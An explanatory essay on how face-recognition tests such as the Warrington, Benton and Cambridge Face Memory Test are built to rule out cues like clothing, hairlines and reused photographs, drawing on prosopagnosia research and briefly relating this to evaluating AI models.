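# How face-recognition tests isolate a single ability, and what carries over to testing AI systems

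## What a test of one ability has to rule out

In psychology, face recognition is the ability to tell who a person is by looking at their face. Most adults can recognise thousands of people this way, but people with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, have severe difficulty doing so. Psychologists and neurologists have had standardised tests of this ability since the 1980s. The makers of those tests ran into a problem that affects any test of a single mental ability, because a person or an AI model can get the right answers without using the ability being tested.

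Duchaine and Nakayama (2006), in *The Cambridge Face Memory Test*, describe F46, a woman who had contacted their laboratory because she had serious trouble recognising people. She scored normally on the Recognition Memory Test for Faces, or Warrington test, in which people look at 50 photographs for three seconds each and then pick each one out of a pair. She said she had recognised the clothing and haircuts in many of the items. On the Cambridge Face Memory Test (CFMT), which Duchaine and Nakayama built to remove such cues, she scored 2.9 standard deviations below the average of a group of unimpaired students. She got about 35 of the 72 items right, and guessing would give 24.

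The *target ability* is the ability a test is designed to measure, here recognising a person from the face. A *confound* is anything else that changes scores on the test. Clothing was a confound in the Warrington test, and for F46 it was also an *alternative route*, a way to reach correct answers without the target ability. Many confounds, such as tiredness, change scores without providing such a route.

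### Who takes these tests

Prosopagnosia comes in two forms. The acquired form follows brain damage from a head injury, stroke or infection. The developmental form is lifelong and occurs without such damage, in people with otherwise normal vision, intelligence and memory. *Face Identity Tests and Inclusion Criteria in Self-Identified Acquired Prosopagnosia* (Burns and Towler, 2026) estimates that the developmental form affects 2 to 5 per cent of the population, while *Diagnosing developmental prosopagnosia* (Murray and Bate, 2020) gives 2 to 2.5 per cent of adults. Murray and Bate point out a problem with their own figure, which is that researchers usually set the cutoff for impairment at two standard deviations below the mean, and about 2.5 per cent of any normal distribution falls below that cutoff anyway.

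Face-blind people use whatever cues they can besides the face to work out who someone is. In *This condition impacts every aspect of my life*, Lowes, McGregor and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 British adults with developmental prosopagnosia and asked how many people each could reliably recognise by face out of context. The median answer was seven and the most common was none, compared with an estimated 5,000 for a typical adult. The respondents relied on voices, hair, gait, jewellery, perfume and knowing who was likely to be in the room. One respondent recognised a dog and talked to the man with it, thinking they had met before, but it was his wife who had been walking the dog on the earlier occasions.

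Lowes and colleagues suggest that strategies of this kind may help explain why many face-blind people score within the normal range in the laboratory. This seems plausible, and it should worry test designers, because the people a face test has to detect are the ones with the most practice at getting by without face recognition.

### False passes and false fails

F46's result on the Warrington test was a *false pass*, a good score obtained without relying on the target ability. The opposite error is a *false fail*, a poor score caused by something other than weakness in that ability. Someone who recognises faces well may still score badly because he left his glasses at home, or because he misread the instructions and picked the friendliest face each time.

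When a test gives the wrong result, either a face-blind (prosopagnosic) person is told that nothing is wrong, or someone without the condition is told they have it. The second error also harms research, because psychologists draw conclusions about how the brain handles faces from the people they have classed as prosopagnosic.

Neither error shows in the score. Duchaine and Nakayama could call F46's normal result misleading only because they also had her poor results on other face tests and her own account of what she had been doing. The evidence is often less clear. Of 11 people who told Burns and Towler that they had lost the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury or stroke, and who took the CFMT, five scored above the usual cutoff for impairment. Some of those may be false passes, and some of the people may have misjudged their own difficulties. Burns and Towler also suggest that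 a person who was well above average before a stroke could lose a great deal of ability and still score in the normal range, in which case both the score and the complaint would be accurate. They conclude that neither self-report nor any single test can serve as the ground truth about who is prosopagnosic, and this evidence strongly supports them.

### What a score can support

Psychologists discuss these questions as *construct validity*. A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, so testers have to infer it from behaviour. Construct validity is how far a score supports conclusions about the construct. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores, not of the test. For example, F46's Warrington score is decent evidence that she can remember photographs of people, but no evidence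 that she can recognise their faces.

Messick named two main threats. One is *construct underrepresentation*, where a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the ability. A face test that used one frontal photograph per person would have this fault, because people also have to recognise faces from other angles and in different lighting. The other is *construct-irrelevant variance*, where scores differ between people for reasons unrelated to the construct. Its two kinds correspond to the two errors above. Irrelevant easiness produces false passes because stray clues let some people answer correctly, as the clothing did for F46. Irrelevant difficulty produces false fails because an unrelated demand holds people back. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that is needlessly hard to read. Long written instructions in a face test would cause the same problem for poor readers.

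Messick's definition includes the word "reliable", which is easy to skip over. The point is clearer with a rough equation:

score = target ability + confounds + luck

A longer test reduces the effect of luck, because good and bad guesses tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove a confound that is stable from item to item. A Warrington test with 500 photographs would have measured F46's memory for clothing more precisely. Checking whether scores are consistent won't reveal the problem either, because somebody who remembers clothes well on Monday will also remember them well on Thursday.

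*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this vocabulary to trials of people working with AI tools, where fluent or wordy output can raise a score even if the skill being studied hasn't improved.

Which variance is irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure, and Messick admits that people argue about it. Skill at explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of some broader mathematical competence. In face tests, the same question arises with hair, which people use to recognise their friends. A designer who crops it out has chosen to measure recognition from the face alone, which makes the test cleaner but narrower. Bindemann and Hole (2020), in *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance*, think that face researchers have gone too far in controlling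 their pictures, and that tight control can remove the very information people use to identify faces in everyday life. Closing an alternative route to the right answer often removes part of the ordinary task too, so the designer has to say exactly what the test is meant to measure before cutting anything.

### A person, a photograph, a memory

For a face test, saying what the target is means drawing two distinctions that everyday language blurs.

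Recognising a person is different from recognising a photograph. Another of Duchaine and Nakayama's participants, M41, also had a normal Warrington score, but he commented that he had been recognising photographs, not faces. When the same picture appears at study and at test, a shadow or a flaw in the print is as good a cue as the face. Bindemann and Hole describe an experiment that shows how much the two skills can differ. Participants sorted 40 photographs, 20 each of two people, into one pile per person without being told how many people there were. Those who knew the two people were almost perfect. Those who did not made a median of 7.5 piles, and none of the 20 sorted the photographs correctly. They had no trouble seeing the pictures, but they could not tell which differences were between people and which came from the camera, the light or the day.

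*More than a sum of parts* describes an older experiment by Bruce that found the same gap in memory. When she changed the viewing angle and facial expression between study and test, accuracy dropped sharply for unfamiliar faces but held up for familiar ones. A test that reuses its study photographs therefore hides this weakness.

The other distinction is between perceiving a face and remembering it. Perceiving a face means telling it from other faces while it is in view, and remembering it means recognizing it later. Some face-blind people report that all faces look alike, and others believe that they see a face clearly but forget it within minutes or days. *Dissociation between face perception and face memory in adults, but not children* (Dalrymple, Garrido and Duchaine, 2014) found impaired face memory in every person tested who had developmental prosopagnosia. Face perception was impaired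 in all of the children but in fewer than half of the adults. Clear separations seem to be rarer when researchers apply strict criteria to individual cases. *Objective Patterns of Face Recognition Deficits in 165 Adults* reports only four people with clearly better face perception than face memory, about 6 per cent of those who met the usual criteria for prosopagnosia.

Remembering a face depends on having perceived it properly, but not the reverse, so a low score on a face memory test doesn't show whether perception or memory failed. Duchaine and Nakayama say this about their own test. They chose to test memory because recognising people in daily life depends on it.

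### Why no task is pure

A face memory test depends on more than memory and perception. The test-taker must also see the screen, pay attention throughout, understand what to do and press the key that matches the chosen face. A failure at any of these points lowers the score.

Psychologists call this the task-impurity problem, and it also arises outside face recognition. Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015), in *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, discuss it for executive function, the set of mental processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal. One popular test has people name as many animals as they can in a minute. It draws on two executive processes, switching between subcategories and keeping track of the animals already named, but it also draws on knowledge of animals. The review *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes the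 same problem in tests of self-restraint in animals, which also draw on memory and attention.

Test-takers also choose how to go about a task. *On interpretation and task selection* argues that interpreting a score depends more on what people do mentally than on what the designer intended. It cites a short-term memory task on which background noise disrupts people under some strategy instructions but not others. The photograph-sorting task is also sensitive to instructions. In a later experiment that Bindemann and Hole describe, people sorted 40 photographs almost perfectly when they knew in advance that there were only two identities. Knowing this closed most of the gap between people who were unfamiliar with the faces and people who knew them.

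A pure test of face memory is therefore impossible, but a designer can aim for a test in which *differences* in score come from face memory. If everyone in the group can see the screen and work the keys, those demands affect every score equally and cannot explain why one person gets 70 and another 45. The designer has to make each other demand light enough for everyone to meet, or measure it separately.

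A test isolates one ability only for the people its designer had in mind. Pressing a key is easy for students but can be hard for a patient with a tremor. Having taken the test before can also affect a score. When Murray and Bate gave the CFMT twice to 70 people who had reported trouble with faces, the average score rose by 4.73 items, more than half a standard deviation on the original student norms. This was probably a practice effect, since they had seen the same faces before. Anyone who compared one person's second score with another person's first could therefore mistake practice for ability.

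No test measures one ability alone, so researchers usually give several tests that differ in the other abilities they require. Duchaine and Nakayama recommend this for anyone who may have prosopagnosia, and they caution against relying on any single test, including their own. Even a closely cropped face carries information about mood, masculinity and attractiveness, which mental processes other than face recognition can use.

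### The Cambridge test and the order of work

The CFMT is now the most common test for classifying developmental prosopagnosia. The test-taker learns the faces of six young men and then answers 72 items, each showing three faces, one of which is a learned face. The first 18 items reuse the study photographs, so recognising the picture is enough to answer them. The next 30 show the six men in new views or lighting, and the last 24 add visual noise, a grainy speckle over the image. The 50 students in Duchaine and Nakayama's original sample averaged about 58 correct answers.

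A designer building a comparable test does best to start by looking for alternative routes to the right answer, both in existing tests and in the first draft of the new one, because these determine what needs controlling. The designer then decides how to crop the images and what to hold constant between the right answer and the *distractors*, the wrong options beside it. The next step is to set the procedure, which includes the timing, the order of the items, the instructions and the way of answering, and which causes many false fails. The finished test then needs a check under conditions where the target ability is absent or of little use. Scores there should fall a long way, and if they stay high, the designer has to look again for an alternative route. The designer should collect norms, the reference scores from ordinary test-takers, last, because any change to the images or the timing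 can make the old averages useless for comparison.

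## Finding out whether a test can be passed without the target ability

One way to check whether people can pass a test without the target ability is to remove the information that ability needs, run the test again and see who still passes. Duchaine and Weidenfeld did this in *An evaluation of two commonly used tests of unfamiliar face recognition* (2003) by covering up the faces in the two standardised face tests in wide use at the time, the Warrington test and the Benton Facial Recognition Test.

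### The two tests, item by item

The Warrington test has 50 pairs of photographs, so guessing gives about 25 correct answers. Duchaine and Nakayama note that the photographs show hair, clothing, posture, emotional expression and flaws in the image as well as the face. A test-taker can get an item right by remembering only one of these, provided the other picture in the pair lacks it.

The Benton test has no memory stage. A target face stays in view above six other faces while the test-taker looks for the same person among them. The full version, known as the long form, has 22 trials, which Murray, Bennetts and colleagues describe in *An Update of the Benton Facial Recognition Test*. In the first six trials, only one of the six faces is the right person, and the picture is almost the same as the target picture. In the other 16, three of the six are the right person. Eight of these trials show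 the faces turned to a different angle, and eight show them in different lighting. Each correct choice earns a point, for a total of 54. A short form has fewer trials, and neither form traditionally has a time limit.

A score of 40 or below on the long form counts as impaired. This cutoff is less strict than it looks, because guessing alone earns an average of about 25 points, with about one from the first six trials and about 24 of the 48 available on the rest. Someone can get the first six trials right just by matching two nearly identical pictures in each, and then needs 35 of the remaining 48 points to pass, 11 more than guessing would give.

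### Covering the faces

Duchaine and Weidenfeld altered the Benton test to leave only the eyebrows and hairline visible. Of the unimpaired people who took it, 59 per cent still scored in the normal range on the short form and 41 per cent on the long form. They altered the Warrington test by covering the face and leaving the rest of the photograph visible, and many participants again scored in the normal range.

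These participants could recognise faces perfectly well, so the result reflects the pictures, which hold enough information outside the eyes, nose and mouth for a person to pass. Researchers who test AI models on images use the same logic when they run a blind baseline, in which they withhold the image and check whether the model can still answer.

Any score clearly above guessing in such an experiment shows a designer that information other than the face is probably helping people answer. Passing is a more demanding criterion, because it requires enough of that information to change a diagnosis. Even so, the normal range on any test extends well below the average, so a participant may have lost many points when the face was removed and still have passed.

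*Contributions of Individual Face Features to Face Discrimination*, by Logan, Gordon and Loffler, helps explain why a hairline is so useful. The researchers used simplified drawings of faces that they could alter by exact amounts. An observer saw a face for about a tenth of a second and then picked it out from two, and the researchers measured how different the two had to be for the observer to choose correctly 75 per cent of the time. They then repeated the test with individual features. Observers needed 1.08 times as much difference with the hairline alone as with a whole face, and 4.47 times as much with the eyebrows alone. They did slightly better with the outline of the head than with the whole face. Only four people took part, one of them an author. The drawn eyebrows also differed only in position, not shape, so real eyebrows probably carry more information. Still, it seems likely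 that people relied mostly on the hairline in the altered Benton test.

### Whether anyone takes the route

Covering the faces can show that people are able to pass the test without recognizing faces, but not that they ordinarily do so when the faces are visible. With the face missing, they have to use the hairline, which they might otherwise ignore.

Logan and colleagues have evidence that the parts of a face are harder to use when the rest of the face is visible. They repeated the single-feature trials with the rest of the face shown but unchanged. The hairline now had to differ by 1.74 times the whole-face amount, up from 1.08, and the eyebrows by 9.94 times, up from 4.47. The hairline information was the same in both versions. This suggests that an experiment with covered faces overstates how much ordinary people get from the hairline in the intact test. However, the viewing conditions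 were very different, because these faces appeared for only a tenth of a second and people taking the Benton test can look for as long as they like.

Results from ordinary test-takers are mixed. Megreya and Burton, in *Unfamiliar faces are not faces*, found that people's scores at matching unfamiliar faces correlated very strongly with their scores at matching the same kind of faces upside down. Turning a face upside down disrupts the way people normally recognise it, so people who are good at matching strangers' faces may be relying largely on a general skill at comparing pictures. If so, many unimpaired people routinely take something like the alternative route on the Benton test.

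However, Benton scores do carry some information about face recognition among unimpaired people. In *Not So Fast! Response Times in the Computerized Benton Face Recognition Test*, DeGutis, Li and colleagues gave a computerised Benton test to 62 such people. Their scores correlated at 0.49 with their CFMT scores and at 0.43 with their ability to name or describe famous people from photographs. The second correlation would be hard to explain if everyone had been comparing hairlines. But a correlation of 0.43 means that the two scores share less than a fifth of their variance, so picture comparison could also contribute a good deal to Benton scores. Taken together, the two results suggest to me that most people use both face recognition and picture comparison, in proportions nobody has measured.

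### Testing people who lack the ability

The uncertainty about ordinary test-takers matters less if we can test people who lack the target ability, because they must pass some other way or fail. In *Developmental prosopagnosia and the Benton Facial Recognition Test* (2004), Duchaine and Nakayama gave the Benton test to 11 people with developmental prosopagnosia. Nine scored in the normal range on the short form, and seven did on the long form.

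Their later study of eight face-blind people, including F46 and M41, reports scores by item type. The guessing column below is based on the number of right answers available in each trial.

| Benton items | Trials | Points available | Expected from guessing | Average of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical picture | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Head turned | 8 | 24 | 12 | 19.4 |
| Lighting changed | 8 | 24 | 12 | 17 |
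| Total | 22 | 54 | 25 | 42.4 |

Everyone in the group got every identical-picture item right, so those items don't help detect prosopagnosia and only bring each person six points closer to passing. The group did worst on the lighting items, though its averages there were still well above guessing. A change of light moves the shadows and can alter how a single feature looks, so someone who compares features one at a time has less useful information. Breaking scores down by item type takes little work, and the designer can see from the results which items to rewrite.

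One objection to using the Benton results this way is that a person with prosopagnosia who sees faces normally but forgets them should pass. The test measures face perception, despite the word "recognition" in its name, and prosopagnosia is usually defined by poor memory for faces. Duchaine and Nakayama accept that this may explain some of the normal scores, but they do not think it explains all of them, because some of the people who passed also had impaired face perception. M53, for example, scored 45, comfortably above the cutoff, but was impaired at judging emotion, sex and attractiveness from faces.

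The objection is not a valid defense of the Warrington test, which is a test of memory. But it does show that the designer has to find people who lack the ability the test is meant to measure, rather than a related one.

When a face-blind person passes, covering everything in the pictures except the face can show whether they relied on other cues. Duchaine and Nakayama cite a face-blind patient, studied by Nunn, Postma and Pearson, who scored normally on the Warrington test but fell nearly to chance when only the face was visible. The patient had been passing without relying on the face, which Duchaine and Weidenfeld's experiment had shown was possible. A designer who can run only one of these two versions with face-blind volunteers should probably choose the one that shows only the face, as long as unimpaired people also take it for comparison, since hiding the hair and clothing may lower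 their scores too.

### Asking people how they did it

Listening to test-takers revealed two different faults. F46 mentioned clothing and haircuts, and M41 mentioned recognising photographs. Cropping out the clothes would have dealt with F46's strategy, but only showing a new picture of the same person at test would have stopped M41's.

People's everyday strategies are a good guide to what they will try in the laboratory. Duchaine described B.C., a 52-year-old man who had never been able to recognise faces. He identified other men by their hairstyle, facial hair or jeans, and had used jeans to tell apart the boys at his elementary school. He was almost completely unable to recognise women. B.C. was also one of the first people with prosopagnosia known to score normally on the Warrington test, which is less surprising given how much hair and clothing its photographs show.

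Some reports reveal cues that a test designer would be unlikely to think of. Murray and colleagues mention people with developmental prosopagnosia who say they exploit photos taken in the same session, in which skin tone and the look of the hairline stay the same even after cropping. Others use properties of the image itself.

People can only report what they noticed themselves doing, so if nobody mentions a trick, that is weak evidence that there isn't one. They may also be wrong about what helped. F46 may have got some items right because the faces were faintly familiar, but credited the haircut. A report like this is best treated as a hypothesis, which the designer can check by covering the cue.

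### Why a normal score proves less than a poor one

Duchaine and Nakayama conclude that clinicians should treat normal scores on the two older tests with caution. They do not say the same of poor scores, which makes sense because using cues other than the face can raise a score but seldom lowers one. Someone who does well on the Warrington test may have recognised the clothing rather than the faces, but someone who does badly has failed to recognise the faces and has not made up for it with the clothing.

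The results of the 2004 study allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Four of the 11 face-blind people, or 36 per cent, had an impaired score on the long form. Suppose that 5 per cent of unimpaired people also get an impaired score, for reasons such as tiredness, and that a clinician who has talked to a new patient thinks it equally likely that she has prosopagnosia or doesn't. If she then gets an impaired score, the probability that she has it rises from 50 per cent to

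0.36 / (0.36 + 0.05) ≈ 88 per cent.

If she gets a normal score, it falls only to

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40 per cent.

With the short form, which nine of the 11 passed, a normal score would lower the probability of impairment only to 46 per cent, so the clinician would learn almost nothing from it. Eleven people are too few for exact figures, and the 5 per cent is an assumption, but the lopsidedness would remain even if either number changed a lot.

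The clinician has to rule out ordinary causes of a poor score, such as bad eyesight, which lower scores whether or not the test can be passed without the target ability. The clinician also has to interpret the poor score as a result on that particular task. Logan and colleagues point to patients who were bad at matching unfamiliar faces but still recognised familiar people normally, so an impaired Benton score is direct evidence of trouble with matching but only indirect evidence of trouble recognising friends.

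Benton and Van Allen reported the reverse pattern in 1972, in prosopagnosic patients who couldn't recognise familiar people but could still tell unfamiliar faces apart. Such cases seem to suggest that the brain handles the two abilities separately. But if the patients told the unfamiliar faces apart by comparing hairlines, the cases don't support that conclusion, and a false pass like this can mislead a whole line of research.

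### Adding a clock

People can pass the Benton test by comparing features. Rossion and Michel thought the format was still worth keeping and that researchers could catch people who did this by timing them. In *Normative accuracy and response time data for the computerized Benton Facial Recognition Test* (2018), they gave a computerised version to 307 young adults, who scored 83 per cent on average and took about three minutes in total.

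Murray and colleagues give good reasons for keeping the format. The test is quick, the instructions are simple, and it is hard enough that ordinary people do not all get full marks. The number of correct faces is also fixed in advance, which avoids a problem with tests that ask whether two faces belong to the same person. People with prosopagnosia lean towards answering "different" on those tests, so they pick up points on every trial where "different" is right.

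The argument for measuring response time rests on studies of patients with brain damage, some of whom reached normal scores on face-matching tests only by slowly checking one feature after another. In one study that DeGutis and colleagues cite, people with acquired or developmental prosopagnosia took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as unimpaired people when not told to hurry. If comparing features is always slow, a normal score with a very long response time would show that someone had used this method.

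DeGutis and colleagues tested the proposal by giving the computerised test to 36 people with developmental prosopagnosia and to their 62 unimpaired participants. They told everyone to answer as quickly and accurately as possible. The face-blind group scored about six points lower, or roughly one and a half standard deviations, but the two groups' response times did not differ reliably. On the trials with three right answers, both groups averaged between 13 and 14 seconds, so some of the face-blind participants must have been faster than the average unimpaired person. Adding response times to the scores barely improved the prediction of who had prosopagnosia.

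The times were nevertheless extremely consistent. Comparing unimpaired participants' times on odd and even trials gave a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, against 0.63 for the number of correct choices. Someone choosing a measure by consistency alone would have picked the wrong one. How long a person takes over a trial appears to be stable, but it reflects things such as age and caution. On Murray and colleagues' revised Benton test, which uses more natural photographs, older adults were as accurate as younger ones but took longer. The slowest unimpaired participant in the study by DeGutis and colleagues had one of the better scores, 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and had probably just been careful.

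This result does not fully rule out the idea. The statistical evidence that the two groups took equally long was weak, and the face-blind group showed a slight trend towards longer times once the researchers had reduced the influence of extreme values. Dzhelyova (2020) also defends the use of times, because they were related to a measure of how strongly the brain responds when a new face appears among repetitions of another, while accuracy was not. DeGutis and colleagues reply that general speed of vision may explain this finding. In their own data, accuracy was related to recognising famous faces but time was not, so their explanation seems better supported for now.

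They also suggest a reason why response times didn't differ between the groups. Telling people to hurry may have stopped them from carefully comparing features. If so, the face-blind participants answered as quickly as everyone else but made more mistakes. Scores on the computerised test separate people with and without prosopagnosia better than scores on the original did, so time pressure may have improved the test by making it harder to rely on comparing features, even though the recorded times were of little use. Comparing the two sets of instructions on the same test would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done this.

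For now, a slow time is poor grounds for calling a person impaired. Murray and colleagues gave both the computerised and the revised Benton tests to 31 people with developmental prosopagnosia and found signs of impaired face perception in 16, but half of those showed it on only one of the two tests, mostly through their times. Counting slow times can also make a large difference to estimates of how many face-blind people have trouble recognising objects. In a review of published cases by Geskin and Behrmann, about 67 per cent had an object recognition problem if either a slow time or a low score counted as one. DeGutis and colleagues, who used scores alone and a larger set of cases, put the figure at 22 per cent.

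Wang, Herrington and colleagues blame inflated Benton scores on the lack of a time limit. A strict limit would at least make it harder to match faces feature by feature, instead of trying to detect that strategy afterwards. Duchaine and Nakayama went further with the CFMT by removing the target face from the screen before the test-taker chooses. The test-taker then has no picture of the target to compare features with, however much time they have.

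## Controlling what the images reveal

When the target face is off the screen, people can still remember a haircut, a mole or a particular photograph and look for it later, as F46 did on the Warrington test. Duchaine and Nakayama therefore had to control the photographs too, and most of their decisions also removed cues people use to recognise one another in ordinary life.

### What the photographs leave out

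The CFMT photographs show white men in their twenties and early thirties, most of them Harvard students according to Murray and Bate. Duchaine and Nakayama cropped each picture until no hair was visible. This prevents people from using the method F46 described, and it removes the hairline that helped many people pass the altered Benton test. It also makes the test narrower. *EGEFACE*, which introduces a newer face memory test with still and moving images, criticises the trimming of hair and ears, arguing that context affects how well people recognise a face.

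Cropping may also change how people process the rest of the face. *Why has research in face recognition progressed so slowly?* (Burton, 2013) describes experiments on whether people judge a person's sex and identity separately. With intact photographs of famous men, an androgynous face slowed judgements of sex but did not affect judgements of identity, which suggests that the two judgements are separate. Goshen-Gottstein and Ganel later found a connection between them, but only in faces with all hair and outline removed. If cropping can produce an effect that intact faces do not show, scores on cropped faces may not carry over fully to whole ones.

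The eyebrows stay in the picture, although they are an obvious feature to match. *The role of eyebrows in face recognition* (2003) reports that people found familiar faces harder to recognise without eyebrows than without eyes. Removing the eyebrows would therefore impair the ability the test measures. It is safer to keep such a feature and change the view or add noise, so that the feature is less reliable on its own.

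Duchaine and Nakayama also removed blemishes, because a mole or scar can identify a man to someone who has noticed nothing else about his face. The Cambridge Car Memory Test, which follows the CFMT's format but uses cars, shows them without badges or logos, presumably for the same reason. Removing blemishes again makes the test somewhat less realistic, since moles and scars do help people recognise each other.

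Even with blemishes removed, some of the six men were easier to recognise than others. The students' accuracy ranged from 69 per cent for one man to 88 per cent for two others. Duchaine and Nakayama thought those two looked the most distinctive, though the order in which the students learned the faces may also have affected accuracy. A designer should keep this kind of distinctiveness, because noticing that a face is unusual is part of recognising it.

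The photographs are greyscale, so nobody can rely on the colour of a man's skin or eyes. Murray and colleagues switched to greyscale for their revised Benton test because, in pilot work, ordinary people could get close to full marks with colour pictures.

All the men posed with neutral expressions. If one had smiled in both his study and test pictures, people could have recognised him by the smile. As a result, the CFMT does not test whether someone can recognise a face after its expression has changed. People often need to do this in daily life, and they do it badly with strangers' faces.

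The CFMT uses only men's faces, which avoids a confound that would shift a whole group's scores without giving anyone another way to find the answer. Earlier studies had found that women recognise women's faces better than men do, while the two sexes do about equally well with men's faces. A test with women's faces might therefore have needed separate norms for men and women. In the student sample, women averaged 58.9 on the CFMT and men 56.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

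Using only men's faces may not completely remove the difference between women's and men's scores. Murray and colleagues also used only men's faces in their revised test, but young women still scored about 3.5 percentage points higher than young men across the revised and computerised Benton tests. They found no such difference among people aged 40 to 60. The restriction also means that a CFMT score gives no direct evidence of how well someone recognises women, children or old people, which is an example of what Messick called construct underrepresentation.

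### Matching within an item, changing between study and test

A designer can crop out hair, but every photograph has some pose and some lighting. These are nuisance variables, which change the picture but are not what the test measures. The designer can hold a nuisance variable constant across the options within an item, or change it between the study pictures and the test pictures. The CFMT does both, because each prevents a different way of passing without recognizing the face.

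Suppose one of the six targets is called Tom, and the test-taker has studied three evenly lit photographs of him, one from the front and one turned partly to each side. A badly built item shows Tom's frontal study photograph beside two strangers, both in profile and lit from their left. Someone who cannot recognise Tom can still get this right in two ways. She may remember the photograph itself, perhaps from a shadow under the chin. Or she may remember only that the study pictures were evenly lit and pick the only option that is.

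The designer might replace the strangers' pictures with evenly lit frontal ones. Pose and lighting would then no longer identify Tom, but his picture would still be the one the test-taker studied, so she could pick him out by remembering the picture alone.

Alternatively, the designer might keep the same photographs of the two strangers and give Tom a new one, lit from above. The test-taker can no longer rely on having seen the picture before, but Tom is now the only man lit from above. If the target is the odd one out in item after item, people will start choosing the odd one out. The mismatch can also cause a false fail if a stranger has the same pose as one of Tom's study pictures and the test-taker chooses him for that reason.

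In the repaired item, all three men face the same way with the lamp in the same place, and Tom appears in a combination of pose and lighting that she has not seen him in before. A rough equation shows why this needs both changes:

match with memory = likeness of the face + likeness of the picture

The test-taker chooses the option with the highest total. When all three options share a pose and lighting, the likeness of the picture adds about the same amount to each total, so it cannot decide the choice. The exception is an option that repeats a study photograph, because an identical picture always matches better than a similar one. Showing Tom in a new view removes that advantage. The equation is only approximate because the same lamp casts different shadows on different noses, so the likeness of the picture is never exactly equal across three men.

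Duchaine and Nakayama also used the same set of poses and lighting conditions for all six targets. In the last 54 items, the right answer can be any of the six. If only Tom ever appeared under a low lamp, a test-taker who saw three men under a low lamp would know that Tom was the answer and would have one face to look for instead of six. Duchaine and Nakayama think people find the first 18 items so easy in large part because they know which face to look for.

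Those 18 items help to teach the faces, and the unimpaired students missed almost none of them. They also count towards the total, even though people can answer them by recognising either the face or the study photograph. Someone who remembered every study photograph and guessed on the other 54 items would score about 18 + 54/3 = 36, almost exactly the average of the eight face-blind participants. A total of 36 out of 72 can therefore come from someone who cannot recognise the men in a new picture, so the sections are worth looking at separately.

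The review *Progress in perceptual research* lists the changes in pose and lighting among the CFMT's advantages. These changes seem to make the test harder in much the same way for everyone. Accuracy was slightly lower for side views than for front views, and the gap was nearly identical in the face-blind and unimpaired groups.

### Adding visual noise

In the last 24 items, Duchaine and Nakayama added Gaussian noise to the photographs, which changes the brightness of each point by a random amount, usually small but occasionally large. The strength of the noise varies from item to item, but the three faces within an item always have the same amount, so test-takers can't find the answer by looking for a cleaner picture.

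One of the two stated reasons for adding the noise section was to prevent perfect scores, because by this stage people have seen each target 13 times. The students got 79 per cent of the previous section right and 68 per cent of the noise section, and only one student reached each of the five highest possible totals. The test therefore still distinguishes between people who are very good with faces.

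The other reason was to make people rely on mental processes specialised for faces, above all holistic processing, which means perceiving a face as a whole instead of as a list of parts. The evidence came from *Categorical Perception of Face Identity in Noise Isolates Configural Processing* (McKone, Martini and Nakayama, 2001), which used morphs (computer blends of two people's faces in different proportions) with enough added noise that no single region of the face reliably indicated identity.

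McKone and colleagues tested for an effect called categorical perception. People see a bigger difference between two blended faces when one looks like person A and the other looks like person B than when both look like A, even if the physical difference is the same. With noise added to the images, the researchers found this effect for upright whole faces, but not for upside-down faces or single features, even with more than 10,000 trials. This suggests that people can combine weak evidence from all over a face, but only when they see the whole face roughly the right way up.

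This makes the second reason plausible, but it does not show that the noise has the same effect in the CFMT, where people remember six men instead of judging blends of two. Murray and Bate say it is unclear whether the noise did what Duchaine and Nakayama intended, and whether everyone with developmental prosopagnosia has a problem with holistic processing. The students' scores on the noise section correlated at 0.74 with their scores on the section before it, so the noise section probably did not test a very different ability. People may already have been processing the faces holistically, or the noise may only have made the same task harder.

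Murray and Bate's results hint that noise affects faces in particular. Their participants, who had all reported trouble with faces, did about equally well with new views of faces and of cars, scoring 16.6 and 15.8 out of 30. In the noise sections, they averaged 11.2 out of 24 for faces and 15.0 for cars. This fits the idea that noise makes scores depend more on an ability these people lack. The evidence is weak, though, because the noise may have hidden less of what distinguishes one car from another than of what distinguishes one face from another.

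For diagnosis, the noise section seems to add little. Murray and Bate found that the first 48 items, without the noise section, were as sensitive to poor face recognition as all 72, and they cite a study by Corrow and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion. Among 30 people who also took a test of famous faces, scores on that test correlated at 0.46 with the first section of the CFMT, 0.53 with the second, and 0.30 with the noise section. The last correlation was not statistically reliable. Thirty people are too few to establish that the noise section is worse than the others, but these results give no reason to think it is better.

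One likely explanation is that the noise makes the items too hard for the people the test has to detect. The eight face-blind participants got about 35 per cent of them right, and guessing gives 33. Someone who guesses at all 24 will score 8 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(24 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 2.3 items.

For a person near that level, luck can move the score on this section a couple of points in either direction, and the section adds very little information. A clinician could reasonably leave it out and use norms for the first 48 items, while a researcher interested in unusually good recognisers should keep it. Noisy images also require better eyesight, which is another reason to be careful with them when testing older patients.

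### The case for more varied photographs

Burton mainly objects that the controls in tests of this kind remove much of what makes face recognition difficult. He cites the CFMT and the Benton test as examples of a common compromise, in which researchers avoid reusing the same photograph but take all their pictures of a person in one session with one camera. He shows four pictures of one woman, all taken within minutes. The two from the same camera are easy to match. Matching is much harder when the camera changes and she lets her hair down. Even with a single camera, moving it closer or further away changes the apparent proportions of a face. People who know the person hardly notice these changes.

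Part of the objection is that two pictures from the same session share cues unrelated to identity. The CFMT is better protected against this than Burton implies. The same camera probably took the pictures of both targets and distractors, in which case its effects are present in all three options and cannot reveal the right one. But using the same camera does not remove cues specific to one man on one day, such as a suntan or tired eyes. These link his test pictures to his study pictures and distinguish him from the distractors. Skin tone is one such cue, and some people with prosopagnosia say they use it.

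The other part of the objection is harder to answer. Burton thinks that recognising a person largely means coping with how much their appearance varies, so a researcher who removes the variation is studying an easier task. *Recognizing faces* (Young and Burton, 2017) describes a statistical analysis of face photographs in which the largest differences between pictures, such as those due to pose and lighting, were common to all faces. Most of the remaining variation was specific to the individual. Brad Pitt's face changes from picture to picture in ways that other faces do not, so people have to learn how each face varies.

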